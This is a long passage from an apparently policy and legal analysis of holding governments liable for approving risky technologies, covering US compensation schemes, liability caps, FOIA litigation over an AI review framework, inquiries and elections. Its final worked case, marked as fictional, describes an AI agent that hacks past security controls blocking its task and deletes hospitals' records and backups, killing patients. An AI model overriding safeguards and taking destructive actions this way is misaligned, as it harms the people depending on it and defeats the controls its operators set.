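The law firm Gallaway Cook Allan warns that councils that face less liability may assess plans and inspect buildings less rigorously. If consents become faster after the change and defects do not increase, supporters of the over-caution argument will have their first good evidence from New Zealand. But the bill also introduces warranties and a fast track for some homes, so the effect of the liability rule will be hard to isolate.

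### Doctors whose patients cannot sue

American military hospitals offer a cleaner measure of defensive behaviour by public employees. Active-duty soldiers cannot sue over negligent treatment there, but their family members can. The economists Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber compared the two groups in a 2019 study and found suggestive evidence that immunity reduced spending on hospital care by about 5 per cent, with no measurable harm to patients.

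The doctors therefore seem to have been somewhat defensive with patients who could sue. The effect is modest, but it appeared even though the federal government, rather than the military doctors, pays the damages. If Levinson were right, we would expect little or no effect, so officials may well care about lawsuits for reasons other than money.

A worried doctor, though, orders another test and usually still treats the patient, while a worried regulator can refuse to approve a product, so that nobody gets it. The study cannot show how often regulators would refuse.

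### A loss the state could not pay

All these arguments assume that the government can pay. Suppose a government that could raise at most $400 billion for damages approves an AI model. Criminals then use the model to disable banks and power stations for months, causing $2 trillion in losses.

Deterrence fails because the government would pay at most $400 billion, even for this $2 trillion disaster. If officials thought the disaster had a 1 per cent chance of happening, its expected cost would be $20 billion to the public but only $4 billion to the government. A government that considered only its own budget would therefore take far too little care over the worst risks.

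The argument from compensation is little stronger. Most of the taxpayers would also be victims, so the government would be taxing people who had lost something to help people who had lost more. That may still be worth doing for those hurt worst, but it would not replace what the country had lost, and foreign victims would compete for the same money.

Tran expects catastrophic AI harm that crosses borders to exceed what any single state can remedy. For nuclear accidents, governments sometimes act as reinsurers of last resort, covering losses above the limit that private insurers accept. This works only if the government can afford those losses.

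Courts might also be least willing to help when a government decision harms a whole country. In a 1983 decision that Cass quotes, Judge Harry Edwards justified immunity partly because broad policy decisions affect many people and could create huge, unpredictable liabilities. By that reasoning, a government is more likely to owe damages for one spoiled batch of vaccine than for such a decision.

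## Compensation funds and state indemnities

A legislature can create a *compensation fund* to pay victims directly, even those who would lose in court, without conceding that any official was careless. It can also offer a company an *indemnity*, a promise to cover part of what the company may owe, so that the company will enter a risky business. An indemnity protects the company first and helps victims only if the company could not have paid them. The United States has used both funds and indemnities.

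| Scheme | Who pays | Who qualifies | What they must prove | What they give up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiation Exposure Compensation Act, 1990 | Taxpayers | People who lived or worked near nuclear tests, uranium mines or certain waste sites | Presence for a set period and a listed disease | Other claims against the government and its contractors over the exposure |
| Vaccine injury programme, 1986 | A tax on each dose | People injured by a covered vaccine | A listed injury within a set time, or else causation | The right to sue the maker, if they accept the award |
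| Price-Anderson Act, 1957 | Reactor operators, through insurance and a levy | Anyone a nuclear accident harms | Causation and loss, but not fault if the accident is severe enough | Damages above a cap |
| Space launch indemnity, 1988 | The launch company's insurer, then taxpayers up to a limit | Bystanders | Whatever ordinary liability law requires | Nothing |
| Camp Lejeune Justice Act, 2022 | Taxpayers | People exposed to the base's water for at least 30 days between August 1953 and December 1987 | That the water was at least as likely as not to have caused the harm | Other tort claims against the government over the water |

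### Fallout

Three years after an appeals court threw out the fallout victims' award in *Allen v. United States*, Congress passed the *Radiation Exposure Compensation Act*. The current text still apologizes on behalf of the nation and describes the payments to victims as partial restitution for "the burdens they have borne for the Nation as a whole". Congress accepted responsibility for the harm but did not find that anyone had been negligent. The French court in *La Fleurette* reasoned similarly when it made the public share the cost of a law that served everyone.

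Doctors usually cannot tell whether fallout caused a particular cancer. The Department of Justice's *Radiation Exposure Compensation Act*, a guide for claimants, explains that nobody has to prove causation. Most people who lived downwind qualify if they spent a year in a listed area between January 1951 and November 1962, or all of July 1962 there, and later developed a listed cancer. Fixed boundaries make claims easy to decide, but they also mean that the scheme pays some people whose cancer had another cause and refuses others who lived just outside a listed county. New Mexico, where the first atomic bomb exploded in 1945, was not added to the downwind area until 2025.

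The scheme stopped taking claims in June 2024, and Congress revived it in July 2025. Roll Call's *Reconciliation law offers radiation compensation to more people* (2025) reported that payments rose to $100,000, from $50,000 for people who lived downwind of the tests and $75,000 for people who took part in them. Prices had more than doubled since 1990, so $100,000 in 2025 bought less than $50,000 had then. Congress also extended the scheme to people who lived near waste from the wartime bomb project in parts of Missouri, Tennessee, Kentucky and Alaska.

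By 6 May 2026 the government had received 29,563 claims under the new law, approved 4,139 of them, worth $293.7 million, and denied two, according to the Department of Justice's *AWARDS TO DATE 05/06/2026* (2026). The low denial rate is probably misleading, because officials had not yet decided 86 per cent of the claims and may have decided the easy ones first. Under the old law they denied about 16 per cent of the downwind claims they decided.

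New claims must arrive by the end of 2027, and the fund closes a year later, so someone whose cancer appears in 2029 would get nothing. Stone (2025) criticises this deadline for leaving survivors unsure whether Congress will renew the scheme. A House bill would extend the scheme by 15 years and raise the maximum payment to $150,000, according to Exchange Monitor's *House bill would broaden RECA eligibility, raise compensation and extend program* (2026).

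### Vaccines

In the early 1980s lawsuits drove several companies out of making childhood vaccines, and Congress feared shortages. In 1986 it passed a law creating a compensation fund, which now draws on an excise tax of 75 cents for each disease a dose protects against, or $2.25 for a combined measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. Claimants bring their cases against the health secretary in a special federal tribunal. The programme has paid more than $4 billion, according to *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025), a report for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation.

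The law presumes causation if an injury on an official table appears within a set time. Congress's original table listed paralytic polio within 30 days of a live oral vaccine, which is roughly when Mary Jane Griffin fell ill. Under the programme, she would not have needed to show which lot her dose came from or that officials had broken a rule. She would also have received at most $250,000 for pain and suffering, instead of the $1.2 million her judge awarded.

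A claimant whose injury is not on the table must prove that the vaccine caused it. Claimants can reject the result and sue the manufacturer, but the Supreme Court held in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011) that the law bars claims that the manufacturer should have designed a safer vaccine.

The tribunal does not consider whether regulators should have approved the vaccine. Griffin's lawsuit forced officials to explain why they had released Lot 56, which a claim on the fund would not have done.

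### Nuclear accidents

In the 1950s power companies were reluctant to build reactors without affordable insurance, which *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) gives as one of the reasons for the Price-Anderson Act. The Act originally combined $60 million of private insurance with $500 million of federal indemnity, and capped everyone's liability for an accident at the total. Congress later replaced the federal money with a levy on the industry. For large commercial reactors, the cover now works like this:

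1. The operator buys $500 million of insurance for each site.
2. If an accident costs more, operators pay up to about $158 million for each reactor they run, in yearly instalments. With about 95 reactors, this comes to roughly $15 billion, or nearly $16 billion with a surcharge for legal costs.
3. Above that, the companies owe nothing. Congress has promised to take whatever action it decides is necessary to compensate the public, but it has set no money aside.

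*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) proposes a similar structure for AI. It puts the second layer of the reactor scheme at about $13 billion, close to its level before a 2023 inflation adjustment. It also describes the government as the insurer of the third layer, although for these reactors the law contains only a promise to act.

The scheme makes the operator's insurance pay even if a supplier caused the accident, so victims do not have to work out whom to sue. They need not prove fault if regulators declare the accident an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence". Regulators decided that the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania did not qualify. Insurers still paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs.

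The cap reached the Supreme Court in *Duke Power v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978). People living near two planned nuclear plants in the Carolinas, an environmental group and a union had sued. The trial judge struck the cap down, partly because it encouraged carelessness and gave victims nothing in return for the rights they lost.

The Supreme Court reversed. It let the residents sue because the company probably could not have built the plants without the Act, and the plants would warm nearby lakes and release small amounts of radiation. But it held that Congress could reasonably cap liability to encourage private investment. Victims gained a guaranteed source of money and Congress's promise of further help, and they did not have to prove fault after a severe accident. The justices thought this a fair substitute for an uncertain lawsuit against a utility that might go bankrupt.

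The justices also rejected the argument that the cap would encourage carelessness, reasoning that it did not weaken the licensing of reactors and that an operator would itself lose heavily in an accident. Nine months later, the owner of Three Mile Island lost a nearly new reactor in an accident. The justices were right that an operator has a lot to lose, but that had not prevented the accident.

### Rockets and contaminated water

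The space launch indemnity covers claims by bystanders. The FAA estimates a loss so large that a launch has less than a one-in-ten-million chance of causing a greater one, and the company must insure against that loss, up to $500 million. The government promises to pay claims above the insurance, up to $1.5 billion in 1989 prices, or about $4 billion now, if Congress appropriates the money. The company is responsible for anything beyond that, and the promise does not cover wilful misconduct by the company.

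Unlike the Price-Anderson Act, the US commercial space launch law does not limit what a victim can claim. It requires the company's insurance to protect the United States as well, which helps because the government is liable to other countries under the Space Liability Convention. Congress made the indemnity temporary and has repeatedly extended it. The 2015 extension covered licence applications up to September 2025, so coverage for later applications depends on another extension.

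The Camp Lejeune Justice Act of 2022 reopened lawsuits that had failed. For decades, people at Camp Lejeune, a Marine Corps base in North Carolina, drank water containing industrial solvents. Many sued under the Federal Tort Claims Act, which follows state law, and lost because North Carolina barred claims more than ten years after the defendant's last wrongful act. The 2022 law removed that time limit for people who claimed within two years. It also stopped the government from using the discretionary-function exception and does not require proof of negligence.

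The Washington Times (2026) reported that the government also offers settlements of $100,000 to $550,000 to people who would rather not go to court. The newspaper put the face value of all claims at more than $335 trillion, about three times the world's annual output. This total is a poor guide to the likely cost, because claimants can ask for any amount.

Congress passed the Camp Lejeune law 35 years after the end of the contamination period it covers, and it passed a compensation law for nuclear testing 28 years after the last American test above ground. Many victims had died by then. These delays are a good reason to set up compensation before a new technology injures anyone.

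### Copying the schemes for AI

In *Who Foots the Bill?*, Tran proposes a state-backed fund for people injured by AI products that companies test in regulatory sandboxes. The fund would be modelled on vaccine injury compensation programmes. Tran compares five existing sandboxes and finds none that clearly makes the state pay. Utah's law expressly excludes state liability.

The argument for compensation is that the state helps to create the risk. It designs the test, chooses the participants and presents the results as a public benefit. Waiving a safety rule can also take away a victim's best evidence of negligence, because a company cannot breach a rule that the state has suspended. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) makes the same point about AI legal advice and concludes that sandboxes need compensation mechanisms.

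A fund is also practical in a sandbox because the authority knows which product the company tested, when, and often on whom. It could therefore define eligible claims almost as simply as the radiation scheme does. In Utah's test of AI prescription renewals, for example, a patient might have to show only that the system renewed a drug it should have stopped and that a listed injury followed.

Tran's argument is less convincing for harms such as disinformation and algorithmic discrimination, which Tran cites as reasons companies cannot carry the burden alone. A no-fault fund still has to identify victims and connect their losses to a product. The vaccine programme can do this because medical research links particular injuries to particular vaccines.

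The main objection to state funding is that taxpayers would cover the losses while shareholders kept the profits. In the paper on cross-border harm, Tran accepts that this objection has force and reports that few scholars support a fully state-funded scheme unless the government is deeply involved in the risky activity or benefits directly from it.

That exception could become very broad, because a government that buys frontier models benefits from nearly every leading developer. A narrower test would be whether the state made the victim's position worse, for instance by waiving a safety rule or blocking a lawsuit. Sandboxes and liability shields would often meet that test, but buying a model would not.

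Another answer is to make the industry pay. *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (2019) points to funds that operate alongside the courts, including the one for victims of the Deepwater Horizon spill, which BP financed. Haykel identifies three difficulties with an industry fund for AI agents:

- Nobody has enough data on the harm they cause to set contributions.
- If joining is voluntary, the safest developers may stay out to avoid subsidising the others.
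- Developers may take less care when a common fund pays for their mistakes, a problem that economists call *moral hazard*.

Compulsory membership would solve only the second problem. The vaccine tax does little about moral hazard, because a maker with a poor safety record pays the same rate as a careful one. Haykel offers a better model, the federal oil spill fund, which pays victims when the polluter cannot or will not, then tries to recover the money from the polluter. A similar AI fund would pay victims promptly, and taxpayers or the industry would bear the loss only if the developer could not repay it.

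### How a cap changes a developer's incentives

Some proposals would cap what developers owe. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, suggest using a cap to persuade developers to accept strict safety certification, but note that it would not limit the harm itself. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* proposes that private insurers cover the first losses and the government cover the rest, in return for premiums or security requirements.

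Suppose an AI model has a 2 per cent chance of causing a $50 billion disaster, and a $150 million safeguard would halve that chance. The safeguard would reduce expected losses by $500 million, so it is worth buying. The table shows what the developer would expect to pay if it could afford the full damages.

| | No cap | $10 billion cap | $10 billion cap, with a fee for the government's cover |
|---|---|---|---|
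| Without the safeguard | $1,000 million | $200 million | $1,000 million |
| With the safeguard, including its cost | $650 million | $250 million | $650 million |
| Cheaper choice | Buy it | Skip it | Buy it |

With the cap, the safeguard saves the developer only 1 per cent of $10 billion, or $100 million, which is less than it costs. The developer would have a financial reason to buy the safeguard only if the cap exceeded $15 billion.

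The last column shows that a government can cover the excess without weakening the incentive if it charges for the risk. The government covers $40 billion of the possible loss, so a fair fee is $800 million without the safeguard and $400 million with it. But the government would need to know the probabilities, and nobody can estimate them this precisely for a frontier model. The early nuclear fee was $30 a year per megawatt of a reactor's heat output, regardless of the plant's safety. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* notes that the nuclear scheme has earned the government a modest surplus, but a scheme for rare disasters will usually show a surplus until one happens.

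A liability cap matters most for the richest developers. A start-up that could pay only $1 billion already ignores most of a $50 billion disaster, with or without a $10 billion cap. Compulsory insurance would improve its incentives if the insurer charged less for safer models.

Rules can also compensate for a weakened financial incentive. If the law required the safeguard, the developer would have to buy it even if its liability were capped. In *Duke Power*, the Supreme Court relied on regulators' power to refuse a licence to an unsafe reactor. The federal review of frontier models is voluntary, so capping developers' liability would remove a reason for care, with no licensing system to make up for it.

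## Accountability without damages

A compensation fund pays victims without finding out what officials did. Other institutions can look into that, although hardly any of them pays anyone.

| Forum | Who can start it | What it can compel | What it can impose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judicial review (US) | Someone the decision harms | The agency's reasons and records | An order cancelling the decision or requiring a new one |
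| Freedom of information request (US) | Anyone | Records outside nine exempt categories | A court order to release them |
| Public inquiry (UK) | A minister | Documents and sworn testimony | Nothing |
| Audit office | The auditor or, in the US, Congress | Documents | Nothing |
| Inspector general (US) | The inspector | Documents | Nothing |
| Criminal court | Usually a prosecutor | Evidence | Punishment |
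| Election | Voters, on fixed dates | Nothing | Loss of office |

### Challenging a decision not to act

The Administrative Procedure Act lets a person harmed by a US agency ask a court to overturn what the agency did or order it to do what it failed to do. The Act makes an exception for matters "committed to agency discretion by law". In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court put most refusals to enforce the law into that exception.

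Prisoners awaiting execution by lethal injection in Oklahoma and Texas had petitioned the FDA. They argued that nobody had tested the drugs for killing people and that untrained staff might cause a painful death. They wanted the agency to require warnings, seize the supplies and recommend prosecutions, but it declined. An appeals court found the refusal irrational. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that courts should presume they cannot review such a refusal. It gave four main reasons:

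- An agency has to weigh its resources, its priorities and its chances of success, and it can do this better than a court.
- An agency that refuses to act usually isn't using its power to coerce anyone.
- When an agency does act, a court has something definite to examine.
- The refusal resembles a prosecutor's decision not to charge someone.

Congress can override the presumption by writing guidelines into a statute. The Court contrasted the FDA's powers with a law on union elections, which required the labour secretary to sue if he found probable cause of a violation. The Court also left open whether judges could review a general policy so extreme that the agency had abdicated its responsibilities. Justice Thurgood Marshall agreed that the prisoners should lose, but thought courts should review refusals like any other agency decision and defer to an agency that was honestly choosing between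 priorities.

The Court's reasons suit a dispute over drugs that affected about 200 prisoners, but they are weaker when a government leaves a whole technology unregulated. The exception for abdication does not cover that case, because an agency cannot abdicate a responsibility it never had, and no federal statute makes an agency responsible for the safety of frontier AI models. The FRONTIER Act would change this a little, because its list of findings that require officials to revoke a verifier's licence resembles the union law.

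People can also petition an agency to write a new rule and go to court if it refuses. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Supreme Court held that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had given inadequate reasons for not regulating greenhouse gases from cars. The EPA had a statute to apply, however. The law on reviewing agency inaction remains unsettled, as a *Harvard Law Review* comment on *Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc. v. FDA* notes. In that 2014 case, an appeals court upheld the FDA's decision not to withdraw its approval of potentially dangerous animal drugs. In 1977 the FDA had proposed withdrawing approval for some uses of antibiotics in animal feed, but it never finished the process.

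Approvals are easier to challenge than refusals to act. In *Heckler* the Court distinguished an earlier case, in which the transportation secretary had approved a motorway through a park in Memphis, on the ground that a statute specified when he could approve one. Courts could review a formal licence for an AI model in the same way if Congress set the criteria for issuing it. The current review of frontier models has no such criteria.

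A developer that the government restricts is in a much stronger position to sue than the people a cleared model might endanger, who rarely have a comparable claim. FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026) reported that, when Anthropic sued over its "supply chain risk" label and related measures, a federal judge found them "illegal and baseless". An official who thinks only about being sued therefore has more reason to clear a model than to restrict it. Damages for careless approvals would counter that incentive.

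### Suits to stop the government promoting a risk

Two American climate cases are the best tests of whether a court can stop a government from promoting a risky activity. In the first, *Juliana v. United States*, 21 young people sued the government in 2015 for continuing to "permit, authorize, and subsidize" fossil fuels (quoted in Justia's *Juliana v. United States*, 2020). They claimed a constitutional right to a climate that could sustain human life, and asked the court to make the government draw up a plan for cutting emissions.

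In *Juliana v. United States*, Hurwitz (2020), writing for the Ninth Circuit appeals court, accepted the young plaintiffs' evidence that the government had long promoted fossil fuels despite knowing that they could cause catastrophic climate change. The plaintiffs still lost, by two votes to one, because they lacked *standing*. To have standing in a federal court, a claimant must show an injury, that the defendant caused it, and that the court can remedy it. The majority thought that supervising a national energy plan was beyond a judge's power. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2025, according to SCOTUSblog.

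In the second, narrower case, *Lighthiser v. Trump*, 22 young people challenged three 2025 executive orders that promoted fossil fuels and asked the court only to stop agencies from carrying them out. The trial judge found that they had shown injury and causation but that *Juliana* prevented him from granting relief, according to Climate Case Chart's *Lighthiser v. Trump*.

The Ninth Circuit went further against the young plaintiffs in *Lighthiser v. Trump*, decided on 2 June 2026. It held that they could only speculate that the orders would cause the agency actions they feared, since agencies might take the same steps under other laws. For the same reason, blocking the orders might not prevent the harm. The judges also thought an injunction would put one trial court in charge of energy policy, because that court would have to decide whether each new permit or lease "implemented" an order.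 They objected, too, to one lawsuit challenging hundreds of actions when Congress had provided for challenges to each.

The young people's lawyers reply that this forces them to fight one agency action at a time while the harm grows (Our Children's Trust's *Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals Dismisses the Case* (2026)). That is a real drawback, because the effect of any single lease may be too small to matter. But the judges also had a practical point, since the claimants wanted to reverse staff cuts, cancelled research grants and even changes to the wording of government websites, and it is hard to see how a judge would have enforced that.

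A suit against the government's promotion of AI would face the same objections. The 2025 AI Action Plan and the June 2026 executive order mostly tell agencies to pursue broad aims, and a company would probably have built its model without either. Courts have been more willing to act when a claimant could challenge a single legal provision and rely on a written right. In 2023 a Montana judge struck down a state law that barred officials from considering greenhouse gases when they reviewed projects, because the state constitution guarantees a clean and healthful environment. Montana's Supreme Court upheld the ruling in 2024. The lead claimant, Rikki Held, later joined the *Lighthiser* suit, where she had no such guarantee to rely on, and lost.

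### Suing for the rules

The framework for the frontier-model review is unpublished, so people outside the government need to find out its terms before they can complain that officials broke them. On 7 August 2026 Protect Democracy, a nonprofit watchdog, asked four federal bodies for the framework's text, its legal basis and the names of the companies taking part. It filed the request under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone ask for government records. It received nothing and sued on 1 September.

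Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) argues that secret rules prevent every other kind of oversight, because Congress cannot supervise a programme whose terms it has not seen and "Courts cannot review action they cannot identify." The group said it wanted only the procedure around the classified tests, not the tests themselves. It wanted a quick answer because each new model is reviewed and on sale before an ordinary lawsuit could end. In a motion filed the same day, Protect Democracy (2026) asked the court to order the release of the records by 30 September, with an index justifying anything held back.

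The first release, in mid-September, was 132 pages long. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that nearly everything of substance was blacked out and that the pages showed little beyond the names of two officials involved. The two sides then agreed on the production of key documents, but the administration declined to hand them over, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

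Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes a letter of 30 October in which the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, which total 60 pages.

| Record | Pages | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July | 7 | National security, a 2015 law on sharing cyber information, internal deliberation |
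| Draft executive order, dated 24 May | 7 | Internal deliberation and legal advice |
| 28 messages naming trusted partners, 25 June to 17 September | 46 | National security, the 2015 law, commercial confidentiality |

The index shows that five weeks before the date on the framework, officials were telling AI companies which partners they had cleared. When Protect Democracy asked for the legal authority behind the programme, the government answered only with the draft order. Other documents may exist outside the narrowed request, but the index shows no sign of a separate legal opinion.

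Some of the government's grounds for withholding the framework look open to challenge. The national security exemption covers only properly classified records, and in August a White House official reportedly acknowledged that the framework was unclassified. An agency can classify a document after someone asks for it, but only under stricter conditions. The exemption for internal deliberation does not normally cover a finished rule that an agency applies to outsiders, and officials had already presented the framework to companies. But the government needs only one valid exemption for each record, and judges usually defer to it on national security. As of 6 November no court had ruled on the exemptions.

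The Freedom of Information Act is also slow for everyone else. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier* reports that agencies received a record 1.7 million requests in fiscal year 2025 and that their backlog was the largest ever. A simple request to the Department of Education took 171 days on average, long enough for Anthropic and OpenAI to release several new models.

### Inquiries and auditors

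An inquiry can get past some of these barriers. Under Britain's Inquiries Act 2005, the chair can demand documents and question witnesses under oath, and refusing without good reason is a crime. In 2023 the government went to court to avoid giving the Covid inquiry Boris Johnson's unedited messages, and lost. But only a minister can set up such an inquiry and decide what it covers, and it cannot rule on anyone's civil or criminal liability.

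An inquiry chair's recommendations do not bind the government, and nobody has reliably counted how many it carries out. The Institute for Government, a British think tank, found in 2017 that 68 inquiries since 1990 had made 2,625 recommendations, and that parliamentary committees had fully followed up only six of the inquiries. The National Audit Office, which audits government spending for Parliament, found in 2018 that no part of government was responsible for checking whether departments had done what they promised. In 2024 a House of Lords committee proposed a permanent parliamentary committee to do this checking. The government has since agreed to publish a list of recommendations from recent inquiries.

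A persistent chair can help hold a government to account after an inquiry reports. Britain's infected blood inquiry investigated treatments that gave more than 30,000 people HIV or hepatitis C, mostly in the 1970s and 1980s. Its chair, Sir Brian Langstaff, kept it open after its May 2024 report to monitor the government's response, and in 2025 he published a further report criticising delays in compensation. But ministers did not announce the inquiry until 2017, decades after most of the infections.

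The evidence is better for parliamentary committees. Meg Russell and Meghan Benton, at University College London, tracked recommendations that seven House of Commons committees made between 1997 and 2010. The government accepted about 40 per cent and eventually carried out a similar proportion. For recommendations calling for major policy changes, the success rate was about a third. The US Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, reports that agencies carry out roughly three-quarters of its recommendations within four years. The two rates are hard to compare, because an auditor who asks an agency to update a database will succeed more often than a committee that asks a minister to reverse a policy.

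By law, Britain's National Audit Office also may not question the merits of a department's policy objectives. It could report that officials had reviewed an AI model carelessly, but not that the government was wrong to promote the AI industry. In the United States, each large department also has an inspector general, who can subpoena documents and reports to both the department's head and Congress. The independence of inspectors general is not secure, however. President Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025, and a judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate them.

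Britain's Public Office (Accountability) Bill would make officials easier to question. Families of the 97 Liverpool fans who died after the 1989 Hillsborough stadium disaster campaigned for it, because police had spread a false story blaming the fans. The bill, which the government introduced in September 2025, would:

- oblige public bodies and officials to be candid with inquiries and inquests, with up to two years in prison for deliberate or reckless breaches
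- make it a crime for them to mislead the public in a seriously improper way
- replace the old offence of misconduct in public office with two new ones, including a breach of a duty to prevent death or serious injury
- give bereaved families free legal help at inquests where a public body is represented.

MPs backed the bill in principle that November. In January 2026 the government postponed its remaining Commons stages, after families and MPs objected to how the duty of candour would apply to the intelligence services. The rules on candour would probably do more to address risky permits than the new offence, because an official who clears a product may have no personal duty to prevent a particular death but would have to tell an inquiry the truth about the clearance.

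### Putting ministers on trial

France dealt with its own contaminated-blood scandal in the criminal courts. In 1985 French patients were still receiving blood products infected with HIV. The American company Abbott had applied to sell a screening test in France, but the French firm Diagnostics Pasteur was developing a rival. At a meeting that May, an adviser to the prime minister asked for Abbott's application to be held back. Officials approved the French test in June and the American one in July, and screening of donations became compulsory on 1 August.

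In February 1999, former prime minister Laurent Fabius and two members of his government, Georgina Dufoix and Edmond Hervé, stood trial for manslaughter and causing injury. They appeared before the Cour de justice de la République, which tries only ministers and consists of three judges and 12 members of parliament. Anyone who claims that a minister's crime harmed them can complain to the court, but a panel of senior judges decides which complaints proceed, and victims cannot be parties to the case.

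The court acquitted Fabius and Dufoix and found that Fabius had helped to speed up screening. It convicted Hervé over two of the victims but imposed no penalty, reasoning that years of public accusation had denied him the presumption of innocence. Many victims thought the politicians among the judges had protected fellow politicians. Michel Garretta, the doctor who had run the national transfusion centre, received the heaviest punishment. An ordinary court had sent him to prison for deceiving patients about the products.

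French law has since become more lenient toward officials. Since 2000, a person who causes harm indirectly has been criminally liable for carelessness only if they deliberately broke a specific safety rule or committed a serious fault that exposed others to a grave danger they could not have been unaware of. In 2023 France's highest criminal court annulled a charge of endangering lives against Agnès Buzyn, health minister at the start of the Covid pandemic, because no law had placed a specific enough safety duty on her. Many American damages claims have failed for much the same reason.

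The main argument for prosecution is that it punishes the person who made the decision, whereas taxpayers pay damages. The main argument against it is that fear of it makes experts less frank. In 2012 an Italian court convicted seven scientists and officials of manslaughter for reassuring residents of L'Aquila before an earthquake that killed 309 people. Appeal judges acquitted six of them in 2014 and left one with a suspended sentence. After such a case, seismologists may prefer to say nothing. Prosecutors would do better to concentrate on officials who lie about a danger, since punishing lies doesn't discourage honest advice.

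### What voters reward

Elections let voters hold a government's leaders accountable without a lawyer, a minister's consent or a broken rule. But voters may judge a government by the help it gives after a disaster rather than by whether it tried to prevent one.

Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra tested this in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009). They compared federal disaster spending and estimated disaster damage in each US county from 1985 to 2004 with the county's vote in the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They followed the same counties over time, so lasting differences between counties could not explain the results, and they controlled for national swings and the damage each county had suffered.

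The president's party won a larger share of the vote where the government had spent more on relief. Spending on preparedness had no detectable effect on its vote, yet each dollar of it prevented an estimated $15 of future damage. At that rate, a president who moved $10 million from preparedness to relief would gain votes and eventually cost the country $150 million in damage. Over the whole period, the government spent about $3 billion a year on relief and about $200 million a year on preparedness.

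Later research complicates the picture in several ways:

- John Gasper and Andrew Reeves (2011) found that voters were fairly discerning about relief. When a president rejected a governor's request for disaster aid, voters punished the president and rewarded the governor.
- Sean Gailmard and John Patty (2019) showed with a mathematical model that rational voters might also decline to reward prevention. They cannot easily tell whether a politician is spending on a real danger or favouring friends.
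- Preparedness spending was so small that a modest reward for it would be hard to detect.

Gailmard and Patty's model offers the most hope, because it suggests that better information could change how people vote. If an independent auditor confirmed that a safety programme dealt with a real danger, voters would have less reason to suspect waste. None of this work concerned the licensing of technology, where voters have even less evidence to judge by, because a careful review that prevents an AI accident leaves nothing as visible as a flood wall.

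In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64 per cent of American adults thought AI was developing too fast and 8 per cent too slowly. The poll doesn't measure how much these opinions affect votes. Somebody who wants slower AI may still choose a candidate based on taxes or immigration.

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures to restrict data centre construction, by CNBC's count. Political Wire reported that they sided against data centres in nearly all of them. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. These voters were willing to stop something before it was built. That does not necessarily contradict Healy and Malhotra, because each measure put one question directly to people who would live near the result. Opponents talked about electricity bills, water and air pollution, according to the news site Capital B. The results are good evidence that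 voters will restrict a nearby nuisance when asked, but weak evidence about whether they would punish a president whose officials cleared a dangerous model.

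## A worked case: harm from an AI model the government had reviewed

The law on suing governments over permits grew out of cases about vaccines, aircraft and buildings. This section applies it to an accident involving a frontier AI model. The accident, its figures and the two licensing statutes below are fictional, but the June 2026 order and the court decisions are real.

A contractor maintains the computers of 400 hospitals, 20 of them in Canada. It uses a frontier model as an agent. Federal officials reviewed the model before its release six months earlier. One night the contractor tells the agent to remove some outdated software. Security controls block part of the job, so the agent hacks past them and deletes the hospitals' patient records and drug orders, including the backups. The hospitals take nine days to recover. In that time 120 patients die, ten of them in Canada, and another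 900 suffer lasting injuries.

The losses come to $20 billion:

- $2 billion for American patients and their families
- $17 billion for American hospitals, mostly in lost income
- $1 billion for everyone affected in Canada.

The developer has only $8 billion, including its insurance, so it can pay 40 cents for each dollar it owes.

Three weeks before the accident, two clinics reported that the agent had deleted their backups. The reports reached federal officials, who did nothing. After the accident, investigators took the version that officials had reviewed and ran it 200 times on a copy of a hospital network. It deleted the records in 12 runs (6 per cent), so the fault was already there during the review.

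The example assumes that the developer owes the full $20 billion, which favors the hospitals because negligence law often excludes purely financial losses. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan argues that courts should allow claims for such losses when a model behaves much as a serious human wrongdoer would. He would also let victims reach a jury without further proof of carelessness when a model clearly fails to perform as safely as people can legitimately expect.

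### Voluntary review

Suppose officials reviewed the model under the June 2026 order. During the review, a tester saw the model delete a backup in a practice exercise and wrote a memo about it. The official who read the memo raised no objection, and the company released the model.

The discretionary-function exception would bar the families' claim against the government. The order, as published by the White House, requires officials to develop tests and decide which models are covered, but it does not specify what they must do about a bad result, so the official had a choice. That choice has a basis in policy because the order's opening section includes both a promise not to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation" and an acknowledgment of new dangers to national security. Under *Gaubert*, a court would presume that the official was balancing innovation against national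 security.

The unpublished framework might help the families avoid the exception, because *Berkovitz* treats an agency's own firm policy as a directive. If the framework told officials to pass every such finding to the developer, the official who withheld the memo had no discretion to do so. The families would have to obtain the framework, which the government has so far refused to release. The order's clause denying that it creates enforceable rights might not defeat this argument, because the families would use the framework only to show that the official had no discretion and would rely on state law for the right to sue.

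They would also struggle to prove a duty, because few people can rely on secret test results. A rural hospital that got the agent through the order's promised help with cybersecurity tools might do slightly better, because it could say that it had trusted the government's choice. But the U.S. Code's *§ 2680. Exceptions* also bars claims arising from misrepresentation, and that bar would probably cover a complaint that officials had vouched for the model. The government resisted a similar argument in *Varig*, where the Justice Department's *Reply Brief for the United States* disputed that certifying aircraft amounts to a warranty that each one meets the safety standards.

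To prove causation, the families would have to show that the company would have acted on an objection, because the order gave officials no power to refuse a release. Their best evidence would be that OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 when the government asked.

### A licence that required test results

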